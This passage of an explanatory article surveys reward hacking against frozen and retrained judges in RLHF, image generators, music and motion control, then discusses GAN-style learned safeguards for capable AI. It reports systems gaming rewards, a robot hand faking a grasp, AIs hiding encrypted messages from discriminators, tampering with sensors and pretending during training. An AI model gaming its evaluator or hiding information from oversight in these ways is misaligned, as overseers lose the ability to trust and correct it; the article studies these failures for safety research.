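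The method also copies the expert's faults. If an expert driver brakes late at every corner, a perfect imitator does too. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) lists this as a weakness of the approach.

### A reward model that stopped getting feedback

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, needed no expert. People watched pairs of video clips of the policy's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The reward model $\hat r$ learned to predict their choices from the total reward it gave each clip:

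$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}}{e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})} + e^{\sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}}.$$

A clip that scores 2 points more than another should win 88% of their comparisons. The policy trained on the predicted reward while new clips of its behavior were still being sent out for comparison, so the reward model was a judge trained alongside the policy.

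To test whether the continuing feedback mattered, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The policy performed poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. A program made the comparisons using the game's real score, so mistaken human judgments can't explain the failure. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the policy changing during training, because early clips cover only some of the situations that a later policy reaches and the reward model therefore captures only part of the true reward. GAD's student failed for a similar reason when its answers grew longer than any its frozen discriminator had trained on.

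### How far a policy can go before the true reward falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this decline in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of human raters. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. They then optimized policies against each frozen proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

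The gold score rose at first and later fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one, the curve for reinforcement learning fits

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, which is zero at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gold score peaks there at $\beta d^*$, and it is back to the original policy's level at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their peaks came later and higher. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its starting point only had the effect of stopping early, since the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty.

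Gao and colleagues also used the formula to predict the effect of retraining. If $k$ successive reward models each cover a distance of $d/k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same every time, the gains add up to

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k).$$

With $k$ reward models, the gold score peaks at $k$ times the distance, and the peak is $k$ times as high. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, one reward model gives a best gold score of 1.36 at a distance of 2.7, while four would give 5.4 at a distance of 10.9. The score still falls after the peak, so on these assumptions retraining postpones over-optimization but doesn't prevent it. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to stop holding when $k$ is too large.

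*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found smaller gains from retraining. The experiment ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and optimizing a 410-million-parameter policy, with a larger reward model again supplying the comparisons in place of people. Over-optimization decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and every method still showed some over-optimization after the fourth. The constant gain per round in Gao and colleagues' formula therefore looks too optimistic. The experiment isn't a clean test of the formula, though, because several methods reset the policy fully or partway to the same starting point each round, so its distance from that point didn't accumulate as the formula assumes.

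Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest ones. Ma and colleagues also benefited from keeping a student's past answers. But pooling gives the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, and when Wolf and colleagues instead sampled from every round to keep the amount constant, the results were much worse. The extra data therefore probably accounts for a good part of pooling's benefit. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) includes the amount of preference data in its scaling law, which explains 97% to 99% of the variation in its experiments.

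Retraining the judge also doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Restarting from the original policy each round was more robust, but it limited how far the optimization could go.

### What image generators learn from frozen rewards

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* trained the image generator Janus-Pro against three frozen rewards. HPS is a version of CLIP fine-tuned to predict which images people prefer. Grounding DINO is an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. ORM is a language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

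Training mostly improved the reward being optimized and similar metrics, while other metrics got worse. Training with HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures and began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The other two rewards led to plain scenes with one central object. With all three rewards, the generator produced bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head.

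The rewards are barely sensitive to such faults, so these images could score well without any elaborate exploit. The study assembled 202 pairs of images with the same prompt, one with a visible artifact and one without. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, little better than chance, and a popular aesthetic score did so in only 42%. Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

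Combining HPS with Grounding DINO gave steadier gains on both, but the colors stayed oversaturated and the artifacts remained. The study therefore added a reward of its own, ArtifactReward, which asks a language model that can read images whether a picture contains artifacts. Its instructions come from an automatic search using about 200 example images, and it chose the clean image in 80% of the pairs. The table gives realism as rated by GPT-4o, for two sizes of Janus-Pro:

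| Reward used in training | 1B model | 1B model with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B model with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

The ordinary rewards raised the smaller model's realism, despite the artifacts. HPS and Grounding DINO each lowered the larger model's realism when used alone, but raised it slightly when used together. A flawed reward can apparently improve a weak generator and harm a better one. ArtifactReward helped in every case, but it is also a frozen judge, so longer or stronger optimization might produce artifacts it doesn't detect.

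Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, left the judge unchanged and altered how the policy responds to it. The usual algorithm, GRPO, rescales the rewards within each group of images made for the same prompt, as Ma and colleagues' training did for answers. Rewards spaced 0.001 apart then produce the same update as rewards spaced 0.01 apart, although the smaller differences may be just noise. Sun and colleagues drop this rescaling and raise the differences to a power above 1, so that small ones count for less. On a test of whether images contain what the prompt asks for, the generator FLUX.1 Dev scored 0.67 with their method and 0.54 with GRPO. But if the judge is wrong about an image by a wide margin, their method amplifies the error.

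### Retraining on reference images

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) retrain the judge in *The Image as Its Own Reward*. Their method, Adv-GRPO, fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) against PickScore, another version of CLIP trained on human preferences. For each prompt, they have eight reference images from Qwen-Image, a newer generator. They noticed that PickScore gives many good reference images low scores, so they treat it as a warning sign when SD3's images score higher than the references on average. They train PickScore as a discriminator only when this happens, labeling the references real and SD3's images fake.

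Training SD3 against a frozen PickScore raised its score from 21.70 to 22.82, and Adv-GRPO reached almost the same score, 22.78. But when 12 expert evaluators compared the two methods' images, they preferred Adv-GRPO's for quality 70% of the time, a difference the scores did not reflect.

Some of PickScore's bias remained after retraining. Evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's images to the original SD3's for aesthetics 72.6% of the time, but image quality got worse. One possible reason is that Mao and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of PickScore's image network, so it could not learn to detect faults that the earlier layers do not capture.

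They also trained SD3 to write legible text in images, using a text-recognition program as the reward. This reward is a fixed rule that can't learn, so they added a second reward for similarity to the reference images, measured with CLIP. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 for SD3 to 0.91, with or without the second reward. For aesthetics, evaluators preferred the images made with the second reward to those made without it 85.3% of the time. This improvement came from adding a reward, not from retraining one, and the images were still slightly less attractive than SD3's.

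The best results came from replacing PickScore. Mao and colleagues put a small trainable classifier on top of a frozen DINOv2 and used it to score both the whole image and random patches. They updated the classifier ten times for every generator step. The resulting images beat SD3's on aesthetics 72.4% of the time, and also beat them on quality and on matching the prompt. Against images from a generator trained on a frozen PickScore, they won on quality 93.5% of the time. The new judge differs from PickScore in its features as well as its training schedule, so the comparison doesn't show how much the more frequent updates contributed.

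### Chords for a live musician

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) used a discriminator to keep music varied. The policy plays chords along with a live melody without knowing which notes come next. Its main reward comes from frozen models that score how well the chords fit the melody. When the policy trains on that reward without a discriminator, it tends to repeat a few safe chords. One musician said of an earlier system trained this way, "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

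Generative Adversarial Post-Training (GAPT) adds a discriminator that learns to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in real songs. The discriminator doesn't receive the melody. If it gives a sequence a probability $D$ of being real, the policy gets an additional reward of $-\log(1-D)$.

A discriminator that learns too fast leaves the policy with nothing to learn from, so Wu and colleagues limit how often it trains. For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator trains once every five updates. After that, it trains only if the realism reward has averaged more than 1.0 over the last three policy updates. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to $D = 0.63$, which means the discriminator rates the policy's outputs as fairly realistic. It trained 27 times in the remaining 800 policy updates.

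In the table, harmony is the share of the melody that fits the current chord, and diversity is roughly the effective number of different chord patterns.

| Training | Harmony, familiar datasets | Diversity, familiar datasets | Harmony, new dataset | Diversity, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating songs only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
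| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony, and the result was consistent across three training runs. The diversity measure isn't fully independent, because it uses features from one of the reward models.

Twelve experienced musicians then played with three anonymized systems. GAPT had the highest average rating on all three questions. It rated significantly higher than ReaLchords, the earlier system, for how quickly it adapted and how much control the musicians felt they had, but not for how well the chords matched. Wu and colleagues had trained ReaLchords on one dataset instead of three and without GAPT's bonus for randomness, so the discriminator may not be the only reason for GAPT's higher ratings.

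The policy still hacked the reward when Wu and colleagues removed a set of hand-written penalties. It produced sequences that broke the basic format of a chord, in which an onset must come before the notes it holds. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences fixed this. No real song contains such sequences, so they should have been easy for the discriminator to detect. But GAPT adds its rewards together, so a high score for fitting the melody may have made up for a low realism reward. Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony from 0.497 to 0.456 and didn't raise diversity.

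### Can a trained discriminator be reused?

Training one judge of realism and using it for many policies would take less computation. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) came close to needing such a judge in *AMP*. They trained simulated characters to do tasks such as moving in a given direction at a given speed, and gave them a second reward for moving naturally. This reward came from an adversarial motion prior, a discriminator that compares the character's movements with recorded clips of people or animals.

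Peng and colleagues trained a new discriminator from scratch for every policy. They thought reuse should be possible in principle, because the discriminator judges style and receives no information about the task. However, all its examples of bad movement come from a policy learning one particular task, so its judgments may not carry over to other tasks. It may also have forgotten how to score early failures. A new policy starts out by falling over, and a discriminator that finished training against a skilled policy may no longer score falls reliably. Farnia and Ozdaglar's GANs deteriorated once the discriminator stopped learning, even though the generator was the same one it had trained against.

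*Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) adds another trainable part, an adapter, to the motion prior. The underlying discriminator still trains on the current policy's movements, so it remains a co-trained judge.

*Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) instead learns compact codes for natural movements from expert controllers, and later policies choose among these codes. This limits the movements a policy can make rather than scoring them afterward, much as searching over a generator's inputs limits the images it can produce. Peng and colleagues found that earlier methods of this kind solved tasks faster than theirs but could still produce unnatural movement, because a new policy could choose codes that were rare in the original training.

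Retraining didn't catch every fault in the characters either. When Peng and colleagues gave the discriminator only body positions, a character that was supposed to roll could end up holding a pose on the ground. The discriminator could have computed speed from consecutive positions, but in practice it needed velocities as a separate input.

### Better than the examples

A discriminator needs genuine examples, though sometimes very few. Adv-GRPO did about as well with 200 reference images as with 1,000 on a measure of similarity to the references, and Peng and colleagues' characters learned a backflip from a 1.75-second clip. Variety matters more than the number of examples. A character trained on clips of walking, jogging and running earned 90% of the possible reward for matching a target speed, compared with 46% when trained only on walking clips. With only those clips, it never learned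 to run, even though the task rewarded it for going faster.

The density ratio explains this pull toward the examples. Suppose 30% of the reference answers to a question are excellent and 70% are adequate. A policy that gives only excellent answers is better than the references, but the ideal discriminator scores an excellent answer at $0.3/(0.3+1)$, or 0.23, and an adequate one at 1. This pushes the policy back toward adequate answers. An answer better than any of the references would score 0. Adv-GRPO's update rule has the same limit. If SD3 became better than Qwen-Image and PickScore gave its images higher scores, that would trigger retraining, and retraining would lower PickScore's scores for the better images.

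A separate task reward loosens this limit. Peng and colleagues' characters learned to walk up to a target and punch it, although no single clip showed both. They also learned to roll when they fell forward, which no clip showed. The discriminator scores only short transitions from one moment to the next, so a new sequence of familiar movements can look natural throughout. The task reward can then favor the most useful sequence.

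Human comparisons have no such limit, because people can prefer the better of two attempts however good both are. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, without any examples of a backflip. A reward model retrained on new comparisons can therefore reward improvement beyond anything in a reference set, as long as people can recognize it.

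When human raters can't tell real success from apparent success, retraining the reward model on their judgments reinforces the error. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand, trained from human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The people comparing clips of the hand had preferred attempts that looked successful, and more comparisons from them would probably have made the illusion more convincing. Gao and colleagues' own experiments can't measure this kind of failure, because they define the gold model's score as the truth.

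## What do GANs imply for AI safeguards that judge whether outcomes look normal?

Some proposals for keeping a very capable AI system safe rely on a learned judge of what is normal. If people ask for a burrito, for example, the system is allowed to pursue only outcomes that a model trained on examples classifies as ordinary burritos. The system acts as the generator and the model as the discriminator. GANs offer years of evidence about this arrangement, but an image of a face is much easier to judge than an action in the world.

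### Conservative concepts

In *Conservative concept boundary*, an essay on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a conservative concept as one that is simple but includes as few cases as possible. Suppose someone gives 3, 5, 13 and 19 as examples of a concept, and 4, 14 and 28 as non-examples. "All odd numbers" fits, but it also includes −1 and $9^{999}$. "All odd numbers from 3 to 19" fits too and includes only nine numbers. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" includes nothing new, so it can't be used to make another example.

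How narrowly a concept is defined matters once a system optimizes for it. An early proposal was to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of outcomes it should produce. The classic objection is that the system might turn all available matter into tiny molecular smiley faces, which fit a simple concept of smiling and take up less room than people. A conservative concept might accept only smiles on living people who feel pleasure. Yudkowsky doesn't call this a solution, since the system could still produce those smiles by giving people heroin.

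Negative examples can't easily close such gaps. Showing the system a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin may not teach it to avoid ricin, and showing it both may not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. Conservatism relies instead on positive examples that happen not to be poisonous. It applies to plans too, so a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them rather than build a nanomachine that assembles burritos.

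Yudkowsky also warned that if a powerful system's safety depends on conservatism, strong optimization may find any loophole in it. He writes that it's possible that "even a simplish and conservative concept would still include some dangerous instances".

Taylor and colleagues (2016), in the research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, considered GANs as a way to learn such concepts. In their example, a system has scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and must make a new screwdriver. It should make a fairly average one, not a minuscule one that costs less. They warned that telling objects apart can be much easier than making them. If the system lacks the exact shades of paint on the real screwdrivers, a good discriminator can reject everything it makes, including usable tools.

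One remedy is to compare only the features that matter. Damani and colleagues do this for stories by giving their discriminator a compressed description instead of the full text, because a discriminator trained on raw text can pick up any statistical difference, such as length or formatting. But the discriminator then can't penalize anything the description leaves out. Taylor and colleagues add that a network used to extract the features may itself be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

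### The argument from faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that learned concepts may be accurate enough anyway. Yudkowsky had claimed that human values are fragile. For example, if a system's goals left out boredom, its ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet networks trained on photographs don't leave out the nose. Grace once saw a face made of neon green goo on thispersondoesnotexist.com, but almost none of the generated faces there were blatantly misshapen.

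On this view, an adult writing down human values from memory can forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory can forget the nose. A network trained on many examples makes smaller errors. Grace names an exception, a system that only pretends during training to have the intended goals. Its real goals could be almost anything, and the comparison with faces doesn't address that case.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, object that convincing faces show only that a network can sample from an existing distribution. People will also want results that nobody has achieved, so no examples of them exist. The obvious way to get them is to search for whatever a learned judge scores highest, but the image that a face discriminator scores highest is not a face.

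The disagreement depends on what it means for learned values to be close to human ones. Let $U(s)$ be the true value of an outcome $s$ and $U'(s)$ the learned value, and suppose they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $s'$ is the best outcome according to $U'$ and $s^*$ is the truly best one, then

$$U(s') \ge U'(s') - \varepsilon \ge U'(s^*) - \varepsilon \ge U(s^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

If every learned value is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, optimizing the learned values loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of true value. A page of good generated faces shows that errors are rare, but it doesn't show that they are small everywhere. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes with true values between 0 and 1, and the judge is right about all of them except one worthless outcome, which it scores at 2. Random sampling will almost never reveal the error, but an optimizer that searches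 all million outcomes will always choose the worthless one. Jenner and Treutlein worry about errors of this kind, such as a reward that is accurate in ordinary situations but also high when a system tampers with its sensors to make everything look fine.

When Farnia and Ozdaglar froze a GAN's discriminator, the generated faces deteriorated. But the result depends on the judge and the search, because gradient ascent against adversarially trained classifiers produced recognizable animals.

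Some good replies to the objection still support Grace's argument. Image generators don't search for the most facelike image, and future systems don't have to either. StyleGAN2 produces an ordinary face even from its most probable random input, in which every number is zero. People's own sense of what a face looks like might also fail under unlimited optimization, as the exaggerated features of cartoon characters suggest. A judge may therefore not need to withstand every possible search.

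How hard a system has to search depends on the task. Grace describes systems that reliably bring about a result, such as a tidy house, through something like a large set of reflexes, without looking for new ways to achieve it. Jenner and Treutlein accept this for easy tasks. But if a task is beyond what humanity as a whole can currently do, a system that does it reliably must, almost by definition, find new and strange ways to do it. The comparison with faces is therefore much less reassuring for tasks that people can't already do.

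### Training a system to imitate people

If sampling is safer than maximizing, a system could learn to sample from what people do. Paul Christiano examined this idea in *Against mimicry*, published on Arbital. The idea is appealing because a perfect imitator "never does anything you wouldn't do", which is a simple way to rule out most catastrophes.

Imperfect imitation is less appealing. In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds, succeeding 95% of the time and knocking over the pile 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can knock them over just as the person does. The ideal discriminator gives a slow success a score of 0, because the person never stacks slowly. If the robot always fails, each failure scores $0.05/(0.05+1)$, or about 0.05. The robot therefore imitates the person best by failing every time, even though people would prefer a slow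 success.

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes Christiano's proposed solution, in which the person also adapts. The person always completes the task but tries to make the discriminator mistake the result for the AI's work, while the AI tries to pass for the person. In the stacking example, the person could start stacking slowly, and the robot could then learn to do the same. The method works only if there is some way of doing the task that both can manage. If the person can only walk and the AI can only crawl, the AI can't learn to move by this method.

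The safety argument is that the game rewards the AI only for fooling the discriminator, not for changing the world. A person is very unlikely to choose a catastrophic action, so a discriminator that recognizes catastrophes would treat such an action as evidence that the AI chose it and give it a low score.

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano argues that an AI and a discriminator trained only against its current strategy could cycle indefinitely, so the discriminator should train against all past strategies. This cycling later appeared in Pathak and Dufour's GAN experiments, where generators that faced only the latest classifiers alternated between two sets of artifacts. Christiano also argues that imitation need not be limited to human ability, because the people who give the demonstrations can use AI systems to help them.

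### When the judge is weaker than the generator

Christiano noted that GANs had worked only when the generator and discriminator were roughly matched in ability. For a safeguard, the more dangerous mismatch is a discriminator weaker than the generator. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a discriminator that can judge grammar but not content, which would train a system to give grammatical answers rather than correct ones.

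In 2026, Damani and colleagues trained a language model to fix bugs in programs, using a discriminator that compared its fixes with human ones. The discriminator learned the style of human fixes without learning what makes a fix correct. Training on its score alone therefore taught the model to make small edits, as people do, but not to fix more bugs. When the model's fixes also had to pass the programs' tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small.

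A stronger judge isn't always enough. A system that is supposed to write an original novel can reword an existing one, and to catch this, a judge might have to compare the result with every novel ever written. Giving the judge access to the system's internal workings would make copying easier to catch, but it would also reveal which novel came from the system, so the imitation game would no longer work.

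Taylor and colleagues also describe a system that draws cats and hides encrypted messages in the pictures' faintest details. Without the recipient's private key, even a more intelligent discriminator can't distinguish these pictures from ones without messages. CycleGAN's training also produced a hidden signal, but without encryption.

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes how to avoid hidden messages by scoring a system on the probability it assigns to a person's actual answers. A system that drew only pictures with messages in them would score poorly because it would assign low probability to the person's pictures, which have none. But a system that can assign these probabilities may be much harder to build than a GAN, and its score doesn't show how good it is in absolute terms. A discriminator can sometimes show this, as when people always solve a Sudoku puzzle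 and the imitator never does, so the discriminator can identify the imitator by checking the grid.

In a discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, Christiano (2016) argued that the danger depends on how much stronger the judge has to be than the system. If a modest advantage is enough, engineers can provide it. For example, a judge that checks 1% of the outputs, using 50 times as much computation on each as the system used to produce it, increases total computation by only half. Yudkowsky asked whether this assumed a judge that the system couldn't tamper with and that would detect poisons unknown to its builders. Christiano thought a modest advantage would probably be enough, but said the biggest open problem for this approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

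### Which of a GAN's advantages carry over?

A GAN's discriminator gets new labeled examples at every update, and the labeling is automatic because each label records only where the example came from. Imitation learning has the same advantage as long as people can demonstrate the task. But a safeguard has to tell acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, regardless of who or what produced them. If nobody has ever cured a certain disease, there are no real examples of a cure, and the ideal discriminator scores a cure 0, the same as a disaster.

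GAN training also depends on errors, which are harmless when the output is only a picture. In the example with outputs A, B and C, the discriminator learns to reject C only after the generator has produced it. A system acting in the world may do permanent damage the first time it makes such an error. Engineers could have the judge score plans or simulations instead, so that mistakes do no harm. The judge would then have to predict what a plan will do, which a GAN's discriminator doesn't have to do because it scores finished images.

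Even a finished outcome may not be fully visible. Two burritos can look identical when only one is poisonous, so Yudkowsky wants the concept to cover the causes of what a system's sensors record rather than the recordings. Taylor and colleagues sketch one way to do this for a system that has to put a sandwich in a room. It computes features $\phi(S)$ of the state of the world $S$ and prefers states close to one that certainly contains a sandwich, $G$:

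$$U(S) = -\|\phi(S) - \phi(G)\|^2.$$

If the features are good at predicting future observations, they should distinguish a real sandwich from a printed photograph of one, because moving the camera would reveal the paper. They may not distinguish a real sandwich from a virtual reality that the system has built and connected to its own sensors, because every later observation would be consistent with a sandwich. Allowing only features that change slowly might help. Just before the sensors switch to the virtual reality, the state still looks unlike a room with a sandwich, and slow features couldn't change quickly enough to match one. Taylor and colleagues presented this as an idea that still needed to be formalized and tested.

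A GAN's generator can influence its discriminator only through the images it submits. It can't edit the dataset or the discriminator's weights. A system that acts in the world might be able to do both. If engineers keep retraining the judge on recent data, the system's actions could also gradually change what counts as normal.

### The case for a limited safeguard

Engineers have often got good results from judges that a stronger search could exploit. They optimized only a little, searched among outputs that a pretrained generator already produced, or kept retraining the judge. A conservative safeguard could use all three methods.

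Quantilization, which Taylor proposed in 2015, combines the first two. Instead of taking the highest-scoring action, the system chooses at random from the top-scoring 1% of some ordinary distribution of actions, such as those a person might take. This makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it was in that distribution, much as filtering a GAN's samples limits how common a blind spot can become. If one ordinary action in a billion is catastrophic, the risk is at most one in ten million per choice, however wrongly the judge scores it. Over 100,000 choices, the total risk could still reach about 1%. The harder problem is finding a distribution that is safe to sample from and whose top 1% is good enough to do the task.

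A simpler rule, to stop once the result is good enough, gives no such guarantee. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that needs a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paper clips. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the target.

Damani and colleagues also provide direct evidence for retraining. They trained a language model on number puzzles with a deliberately flawed checker. Training on the checker alone led to reward hacking. Adding a discriminator that kept learning from human examples raised the share of puzzles truly solved from 20% to 60%, with very little hacking. However, the benchmark was simple, and the discriminator had demonstrations of the right behavior to learn from.

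The discriminator also has to keep up with the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses extra discriminator updates, stored examples, and a cap on the reward for each token. But keeping up isn't always enough. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cautions that a policy and its evaluator can settle into a better-hidden form of reward hacking, much as GANs developed new artifacts when old ones were penalized.

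Yudkowsky suggested another use for the judge, which is to flag unusual steps in a plan so that a person can check them before the system acts. Pathak and Dufour's results offer some support for keeping a judge out of the optimization, since a classifier could often still detect a generator's images when the generator had not trained against it. But if engineers keep adjusting a system until the flags stop appearing, they are optimizing against that judge too.
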